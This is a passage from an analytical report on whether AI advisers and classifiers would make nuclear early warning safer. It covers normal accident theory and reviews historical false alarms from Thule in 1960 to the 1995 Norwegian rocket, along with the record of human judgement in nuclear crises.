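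In Perrow's theory, two properties of a system make accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that a system with both properties should perhaps not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe. His theory challenges the stabilising argument's unstated assumption that an adviser that makes fewer errors would lead to fewer accidents in the command system.

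The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, he argued that large arsenals are complex by necessity and tightly coupled "by design", because they must be able to retaliate promptly. He also added organisational politics to Perrow's account, arguing that senior officers have reason to blame accidents on junior ones, who then have reason not to report them. His research for *The Limits of Safety* uncovered previously unknown near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, from which he thought the military had learned little. Under-reporting also weakens the hope that users will learn an AI system's limits in peacetime, since they can learn only from the errors that someone reports.

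Engineers usually compensate for unreliable parts by adding backups. Sagan warned that backups make a system harder to understand and can bring common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards thought to be independent. During the Cold War, the Air Force kept a B-52 circling over its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to establish whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one of them had exploded, the safeguard would have produced false evidence of an attack. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how a piece of zirconium, added to a civilian reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off in 1966, stopped the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

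An AI checker could fail in a similar way if it learned from the same satellite data as the alarm system it was checking. Suppose that the alarm system and the checker each wrongly report an attack in one case in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million cases. Suppose that a shared fault also causes both to report a false attack once in 10,000 cases. That fault would cause about 99 per cent of their joint errors, and making the checker ten times more accurate would reduce the total by less than 1 per cent.

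Accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers intended. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. Following its specification, the software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

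Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, also describes a 2005 analysis of the American missile-defence system, using a fictionalised version of the system. It was supposed to prepare an interceptor for launch only while it was following at least one "active" radar track. The analysts found that an operator could switch off every rule for retiring old tracks, which would then stay active indefinitely. One mistaken command could then ready the launch station when there was no target.

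Leveson concludes that the military should keep AI out of NC3 because nobody can provide enough assurance that it is trustworthy. She attributes past safety to conservative engineering that avoided software in critical functions. This explanation fits her main example, the mechanical devices that prevent accidental detonation, better than it fits early warning, which has relied on computers for decades.

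Leveson, Dulac and colleagues call Perrow's general theory of complex systems "unnecessarily pessimistic", because backups are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen coupling. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. In nuclear warning, separate algorithms for each sensor and a policy of delayed retaliation would both loosen the coupling. Perrow himself recommended modular designs, and he apparently thought that backups worked well in American missile warning. A summary of his book, reproduced in *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), describes crews dismissing frequent false alarms by checking independent sensors.

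Another reply is to measure the risk of the whole system. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in ten million a year, and assess their entire command systems against it. Analysts would start with an event such as an AI system generating false threat data, then estimate the chance that each later safeguard, human or automatic, would fail to stop it. The approach comes from civil nuclear regulation, where American regulators set a target in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

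Leveson's work casts doubt on such calculations. She argues that software and human failures are not random events to which analysts can assign probabilities, and that studying components separately misses the effects of their interaction. Saltini and Pan accept that their methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be useful because it would show that promising human control is not enough.

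Normal accident theory is also difficult to test. It predicts that accidents will happen over time, but not when, so decades without an accidental launch do not refute it. The theory also applies to nuclear command without AI, so its supporters need to show that AI would add complexity or tighten the coupling. A filter that only marks doubtful tracks on a screen adds little of either, but AI agents that act across several networks could add a lot of both. Shanahan regards such agents as an enormous risk to nuclear operations.

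### The wrong errors to reduce

The remaining objection is that fewer errors by a nuclear adviser would not mean more stability, because the main dangers lie elsewhere. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is concerned about AI in systems that have no formal nuclear role. For example, image-recognition software might misidentify some vehicles, and a language model might repeat the mistake in a summary. The mistake could then end up in an intelligence assessment read by nuclear planners who did not know that AI was involved. The president's nuclear adviser, human or machine, could reason perfectly from that assessment and still be wrong.

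Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions, though he warns that no current simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. In 2025 he saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3, which is hard to reconcile with the Space Force's work on a false-track filter. His main point applies either way, because AI could shape what leaders believe even if their government kept it out of its nuclear systems entirely.

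A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers predicted that AI would make people more likely to start a nuclear war by intensifying arms races, spreading misperception and shortening the time for decisions. It predicted that political leaders would still keep the decision to use nuclear weapons and would not blindly follow an AI system's advice against their own judgement.

On arms races, the commentary pointed out that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against the American 3,700, but that leaders seem to regard any lag in AI as a total loss of control. A rival's AI capabilities are also hard to estimate because they can't be counted like missiles. In the 1950s, Americans overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had, and this imagined Soviet lead contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

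Geist and Lohn's Alarmists argued that Russia and China, which rely on mobile missile launchers to survive a first strike, might fear that AI could find the launchers. A state that believed its launchers were vulnerable might strike first or build more weapons, whether or not AI could find them. RAND's modelling suggested, though, that destroying a launcher would remain difficult even with its location known. The launcher can move before warheads arrive, so covering just one could take three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight.

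The argument about time is less convincing. According to the commentary, hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to help them manoeuvre around sensors, cut the time for a decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. But a rocket still has to launch them, and American infrared satellites can detect its exhaust. The weapons may do more to delay radar confirmation and identification of the target than to delay the first warning. Short decision times are still bad for judgement. The commentary notes that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days, and that officials later had time to reject them.

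Mineiro's answer applies here too, since faster analysis could restore some of that time. Shanahan also accepts that AI could help stability in some contexts, including by improving early warning. Dangers elsewhere do not justify tolerating avoidable errors in a warning system. If such errors accounted for a tenth of the total risk of nuclear war, halving them would reduce the total by 5 per cent, provided the other risks stayed the same. Opponents of the stabilising argument would have to show that the same AI raises those other risks by more than it reduces this one, perhaps because a government that trusts its warning system keeps its forces readier to fire.

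The AI Frontiers commentary also raises a problem for both sides. If leaders will not follow an AI system's advice against their own judgement, bad advice may do little harm, but good advice will not stop a president who is about to make a mistake.

### What the evidence has to decide

The disagreement comes down to seven questions.

1. Did past false alarms come from faults that better interpretation of the data would have caught, or from faults that would have misled an AI system as well?
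2. How often have people made serious mistakes in judging nuclear warnings and crises, and how often has their judgement corrected a mistake by a machine?
3. How low would an AI system's error rate have to be for officers to believe its warnings, given how rarely a real attack occurs?
4. Could testing show that a system had reached such a rate, including against an opponent trying to fool it?
5. Do people make fewer mistakes with AI advice than without it?
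6. Do current language models show good judgement in simulated nuclear crises, and would their behaviour there carry over to a real one?
7. Would fewer warning errors lower the overall risk of nuclear war, or would governments respond in ways that cancelled the gain?

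## False alarms in American and Soviet early warning

The famous false alarms of the nuclear age had different causes, which affect whether better software could have prevented them. Some began in a sensor, where a better classifier might have removed them. Others began after the computers had finished interpreting the sensor data, and one began with a real rocket whose purpose the radar crew did not know. These differences are lost when the alarms are described, as they often are, as a single story of a machine failing and a sensible officer correcting it.

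The American false alarms are much better documented than the Soviet ones. The defence secretary, two senators and Congress's auditors all wrote accounts of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 within about 18 months, and archivists have since obtained many internal papers. For the Soviet and Russian cases, historians rely mainly on memoirs and interviews given years later.

### The moon over Thule

In October 1960 the US Air Force had just opened the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland. Its four search radars, each with a reflector longer than a football field, sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path and where it would land.

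On 5 October the rising moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. The moon had also climbed too slowly to be a missile. It took 20 minutes to rise 3.5 degrees, while the system's planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes.

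Accounts of the mood differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the system rated the attack 99.9 per cent certain, and that some sources describe a calm check and others panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent and bombers waiting on runways. Ray worked from Air Force records, so he is the better guide to the sequence of events, but as an official historian he had little reason to dwell on panic. Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), adds that NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made a surprise attack that day hard to believe.

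The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but according to Wright, nobody had considered the moon. An echo from the moon takes about 2.5 seconds to return, while one from the limit of the radar's range takes about 0.03 seconds, so the equipment had presumably matched the moon's echo to a later pulse. Thule also lacked a tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. The Air Force had left it out of the first phase to stay within budget, and builders did not finish one until July 1961.

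Engineers soon stopped echoes from the moon from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Test equipment inside the station and vehicles driving near the reflectors produced signals in only one fan, so NORAD's staff dismissed them. Satellites and their debris crossed both fans and caused more trouble until engineers installed a filter for them in July 1961. In less than a year, the station's builders had found three new sources of false alarm, all of them only after the radars were running. Geist and Lohn's workshop participants expected this sort of trouble in a break-in period, and here it passed fairly quickly.

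### How many alarms were routine

By 1979 the United States had infrared satellites as well as radars, and officers dealt with doubtful signals through three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at four command posts compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the president. As Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee, nobody had ever convened one. The two senators gave these counts for the lower levels:

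| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

In the first half of 1980, officers held about 12 missile display conferences a day. Over the full 18 months, they considered a possible threat roughly every four days. Few of these events probably felt like the brink of war to the people on the line. Some were not false alarms in the strict sense, since a real Soviet test could prompt a conference, and officers called some routine ones only because they had repositioned a sensor. The monthly rate of routine conferences nearly tripled between the two periods, and the senators gave no reason for the increase.

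These numbers are encouraging for developers of AI warning software because they imply that there were thousands of unusual signals a year and that someone examined and resolved each one. Hart and Goldwater explained that the system already compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles, a task suited to a classifier.

However, the counts leave out a more important kind of error, the false messages that computers and communication links sent without any outside cause. All 3,703 routine conferences began either with a sensor detecting something physical or with a change to the sensors. NORAD's spokesmen thought the false messages might occur two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. The two most serious American alarms of the period both began in the computers, so an archive of sensor tracks would have contained nothing like them.

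The other two threat assessment conferences did begin with something in the sky. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski the experience had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

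The second began with real missiles, which the Soviet Union fired from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise in March 1980. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that NORAD's computers had used the first part of one track to project a range of possible landing points that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had begun to roll. More accurate software might have narrowed the range sooner, but there may be too little data in the first moments of a flight for software or people to do so.

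### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The picture was convincing because it came from a simulation of such an attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing software on its new computer system, 427M, when the simulated attack moved "inexplicably" to the regular display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure exactly, and in March 1980 its commander still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

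Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The crew at NORAD could not immediately tell that the display was false, and they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. But Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's war room also received some data directly from the sensors. Officers at both places noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and NORAD's own staff began to see them after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

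By that time ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert of bombers and missiles. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the false alarm and had access to the records. His version is probably right, and some later accounts may have mixed in details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

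The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read the press reports and wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The administration replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. But Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, noted privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Afterwards the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the live system without warning and coordination. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

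A classifier trained to recognise attacks would have confirmed the false alarm that morning, and the better it was at recognising them, the more confident it would have been. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the displays showed the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. Officers rejected the alarm because the sensor data showed no attack. Fairly simple software could also compare the displays with the sensor data.

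### The chip that turned zeros into twos

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of the following summer. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 the chip, which was in the machine that assembled the messages, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

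The first error, on 28 May, put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. At 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles fired from submarines, and then 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. New missiles then appeared on the display. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the war room's own screen began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had all already landed, which officers in the Pentagon had some reason to doubt because the building was undamaged.

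Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing.

Even so, SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first false display. The duty officer in the war room convened a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference set off precautions of its own, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed the alarm was false. Budura's NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) records that the Atlantic commander's headquarters meanwhile wrongly reported signs of missiles.

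Three days later, engineers set up the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference this time, although GAO later listed it as one. SAC stood down after 17 minutes. NZPA-Reuter's newspaper report *Second false 'alert'* said each June alert had lasted three minutes before other information showed it to be false, which may be roughly when officers stopped believing the displays.

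Between the two alarms, engineers had installed a program to intercept the error if it came back, but the program failed to catch it. They had written it for one specific fault that they had seen three days earlier. A learning system might have coped better with a slightly different version of the fault, but the failure shows that software can miss even the errors its makers have in mind.

The permanent changes were mostly simple. NORAD gave its test messages a format that could not be mistaken for an attack, checked that outgoing warnings matched the data behind them, and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The chip's failure was still not fully explained in July, when Brown told Carter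 that NORAD could not reproduce it in tests.

The best-known anecdote of these years probably dates from 3 June 1980. According to the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dated the incident to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980, which fits the hour better.

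Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. Brown was less comfortable and told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". The November alarm had followed a mistake in testing, but the later ones were failures of the computer system itself. Scott Sagan later argued that the outcome might have been worse if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thought that officials had avoided asking why the command system was so easy to upset by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape.

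The senators also raised a less discussed risk, that crews might miss a real attack. They asked whether the crews could have recognised one if stray data had preceded it, given the confusion that continued even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. Brown, too, worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Better filtering would help prevent such a miss even if no false alarm ever led to war. A later GAO review found that NORAD had dealt with known problems but that "the false events have not stopped".

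In 1979 and 1980, officers could quickly reject the false attack warnings because some sensor data reached them without passing through the faulty equipment. A single fused display would remove that safeguard. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants in a February 2026 expert meeting thought that using AI to integrate data from early-warning sites might increase the risk of accidental error, although AI could also improve the processing of intelligence and surveillance data.

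### Sunlight on the clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's most famous false alarm became public only in the 1990s, when General Yury Votintsev, the former commander of its missile-defence forces, described it in his memoirs. Most of the detail comes from later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty that night. David Hoffman tells Petrov's story in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko warning satellites. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The computer reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile and gave the report its highest reliability rating. It then reported four more launches.

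Oko satellites flew in elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a missile's plume would stand out against black space and not be confused with light from the ground and clouds. But near the autumn equinox, the alignment of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields caused sunlight to reflect off high clouds into the sensor, and the software misidentified the reflections as plumes.

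Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false about five minutes after it began. He gave several reasons in later interviews. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He knew the system well, and knew that it had entered service only the year before and still had faults. Operators studying the satellite's images could not see a launch. Soviet radars had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because missiles from Montana would not have risen into their view for many minutes. Petrov said he had put the chance that the alarm was real at about even. It is hard to infer from one officer's correct guess what others would have done in his position.

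His first reason is also weaker than it sounds, because Soviet planners worried about a small strike on their leaders and command posts, which might begin with a handful of missiles. He had stronger evidence in the satellite's images, which did not clearly support the computer's report.

How close the alarm came to causing a launch is disputed. No evidence has emerged that Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that no one could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data, which would make Petrov one safeguard among several. The system was supposed to work that way, but nobody can know how the leadership would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack.

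Soviet engineers later changed the software and checked Oko's reports against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which viewed the missile fields from another angle. Investigators reprimanded Petrov for not filling in his log during the alarm, and he replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

A better classifier would have been more useful in this case than in the other famous ones. The error was in interpreting a real signal, and its cause was predictable because the sun's position is easy to calculate. A program trained on several years of reflections might well have marked these as doubtful. But Oko had been in service for only about a year, so its developers had little data from equinoxes to train such a program.

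### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than those they had used before. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometres and fell near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected the rocket as it rose. From there it looked rather like a Trident missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long considered that an attack might open with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars, so seeing only one was less reassuring than it might seem. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase let him confer with his defence minister and the chief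 of the General Staff.

Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for ordering a response. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, argued the same year that Western accounts exaggerated the danger, because the warning system had worked as designed. Yeltsin may have exaggerated it as well. His army was fighting a damaging war in Chechnya, and a story in which he calmly handled a nuclear emergency could have improved his image.

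On both readings, the radar worked properly. It detected a real ballistic rocket and tracked it correctly. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the message never reached the radar crew. Officials later revised the procedures for passing on such notices. Giving the crew a list of announced launches would have helped more than any improvement to the radar's software, though an AI system that searched government correspondence for such announcements might have found the letter.

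### RYaN and the reports it received

In all these cases officers had minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. The KGB's RYaN programme, named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", tried to detect preparations for an attack. The programme, which Horowitz and colleagues call VRYAN, is the closest Cold War precedent for using AI to judge a rival's intentions.

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the programme in May 1981. According to a later American review of the period, summarised in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, Soviet radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack. The Pershing II missiles that the United States was about to deploy in Europe could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. Andropov's motive therefore made some sense, because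 if Soviet leaders could no longer count on detecting an attack in time, they needed signs of it before the launch.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its officers to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, the movements of senior officials and their families, and activity at blood-donor centres. It also told them to track the price of blood, although British donors were not paid. A later KGB list in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service, contains 292 indicators covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

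The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet power with American power. According to a top-secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed American intelligence, the model used some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. It set American strength at 100. Soviet officials thought their country was safe with a score of 60 or above, and treated 40 as a danger line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. Writers often treat the model and RYaN as one system, but it is unclear how much, if any, of the reporting on lit windows was entered into the computer.

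It is clearer how the reporting rules distorted the information. Officers abroad had to report every two weeks, even when nothing had happened, and Moscow wanted their observations without interpretation. An officer who wrote that everything was normal risked looking lazy. According to Gordievsky, he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and the details led to more requests.

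Suppose that a certain sign appears in nine out of ten weeks when an enemy is preparing to attack, and in one out of ten ordinary weeks. An honest report of the sign should then multiply the odds of an attack by nine. But if officers eager to please report it in five out of ten ordinary weeks, a report should multiply the odds by only 1.8. A computer that receives reports of five such signs and treats them as honest and independent will multiply the odds by about 59,000, when the right figure is about 19. The KGB may not have calculated in this way, but any system that weighs evidence will go wrong if the evidence is less informative than its designers assume.

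Historians disagree about whether RYaN brought the world closer to war. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 report, as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded instead that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2014), which fought for years to have that report released, acknowledges that some people doubt there was a genuine Soviet war scare. Simon Miles, one of the doubters, used Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that RYaN was at too early a stage in 1983 to have had the influence others attribute to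 it.

If Miles is right, Soviet leaders received hardly any machine advice from RYaN, so the programme is not evidence that such advice pushes leaders towards war. Gordievsky's account of the reporting rules could still be accurate, and it is more useful to anyone designing an AI adviser. An AI system that searched intelligence for signs of preparation for war would depend on reports from officers who knew what their superiors wanted to hear.

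### Where better interpretation would have helped

For each case, the table gives a judgement on whether software that interpreted the same data more accurately would have prevented the alarm or ended it sooner. Such software seems more likely to have helped when the error began in a sensor than when it began elsewhere.

The historical record probably understates what such software can do. The famous cases are the false alarms that got past the existing filters, often because their causes were new. After 1961 the filters at Thule kept removing echoes from the moon and from satellites, but people rarely write about alarms that were prevented. Little is publicly known about the 147 possible threats that American officers discussed in 1979 and early 1980, and most of them may have been the kind of ambiguous signal that a classifier can sort.

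| Case | What failed | What caught it | Would a better classifier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar and computer treated the moon as a threat | Lack of impact predictions | Yes, if it had checked distance and speed; the eventual remedy was a filter |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | Assessment by duty officers | Probably; this is an ordinary classification task |
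| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack entered the live display | Direct data from satellites and radars | No; the data imitated a real attack |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Early tracking left the landing point of a real missile uncertain | Further tracking to impact | Perhaps, by narrowing the range of landing points sooner |
| NORAD, May and June 1980 | Chip put false numbers into outgoing messages | Silent sensors and contradictory displays | No; the fault came after the data analysis, though a consistency check would have helped |
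| Oko satellites, September 1983 | Software took reflected sunlight for missile plumes | Petrov's doubts about the small number of missiles, the new system and the images | Yes, though its developers would have had few earlier examples |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Launch notice did not reach the radar crew | Further tracking, which showed the rocket heading out to sea | Hardly; the radar was right, and the crew needed the notice |
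| RYaN, from 1981 | Reporting rules rewarded alarming observations | Possibly nothing; some officers abroad privately disbelieved the reports | No, unless it could correct for the bias in the reports |

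## How error-prone human judgement has been

We need an error rate for people to judge whether an AI system is less error-prone than they are. Nobody has published one for nuclear warning, and the known false alarms are a poor basis for estimating one.

### Why past cases do not give an error rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one, and people near the top of the chain of command have had few chances. Bennett, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation, and 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have considered it. *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), lists 13 cases of near use since 1962. Only some of these cases required anyone to judge whether a warning was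 real.

There have probably been other such episodes. Aghlani, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, points out that nuclear states have every reason to hide those that would embarrass them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD had not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

Every known case also ended without nuclear war, but this is partly survivorship bias. If a false alarm had led to a full exchange between the superpowers, there might be no historians to record it. A mistaken launch of one or two missiles would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of such a launch is some evidence, though not much, that people judge well. There is no evidence on whether crews would miss a real nuclear missile attack, because none has ever occurred.

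Officers lower in the chain of command have a better record. Barrett and colleagues use annual counts that total 999 American missile display conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983. In the same years officers held six threat assessment conferences and never convened the conference that would have brought in the president. But 999 cases without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a false warning would have gone to the president about three times in those seven years. The counts also mostly cover peacetime, and they do not measure unaided judgement, because the officers had computers and a second type of sensor to help them.

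The counts also can't show how other officers would have handled the most dangerous alarms. Armed forces could estimate how typical Petrov's response in 1983 was by giving many crews the same simulated warning. They presumably have such results from exercises but don't publish them.

### Good judgement or good luck

On the more reassuring reading of this history, which Hart and Goldwater shared, human judgement is a dependable last check on the machines.

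Lewis and colleagues found that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", had prevented disaster on several occasions (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2014). This reflects well on the individuals, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the system, because the next officer might follow the rules. They concluded that "the world has, indeed, been lucky" (quoted in Science 2.0).

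Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* that luck explained part of the American nuclear safety record. In one of his cases, on 28 October 1962, the last day of the most dangerous phase of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the simulation with the satellite. Nobody caught the error before the predicted time of impact, and NORAD learned that the report was false only when nothing exploded.

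Benoît Pelopidas, who also co-wrote the Chatham House study, has since argued that scholars and officials mistake luck for control. By luck he means, roughly, that a disaster was avoided for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, or even because a safeguard failed. An example would be an officer who prevents a war by ignoring his instructions.

The two readings mostly agree about what happened. They differ over what would have happened with other people on duty or in worse circumstances, and the peaceful outcomes do little to settle that. If each of the 13 cases on the Chatham House list had a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear use, all 13 would still have ended peacefully about 25 per cent of the time. If the chance were one in 100, that figure would be about 88 per cent. The outcomes therefore favour the lower probability, but only by about three and a half to one, so a reader who began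 with a strong opinion either way could reasonably keep it.

### Two cases where the outcome was bad

Mistakes outside nuclear command and control are useful evidence because people survived to investigate them. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. It was following a commercial route and its transponder was sending a civilian code. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew had intelligence reports of Iranian F-14 fighters at the airport. Someone in the control room identified the aircraft as an F-14, and others then reported that it was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing.

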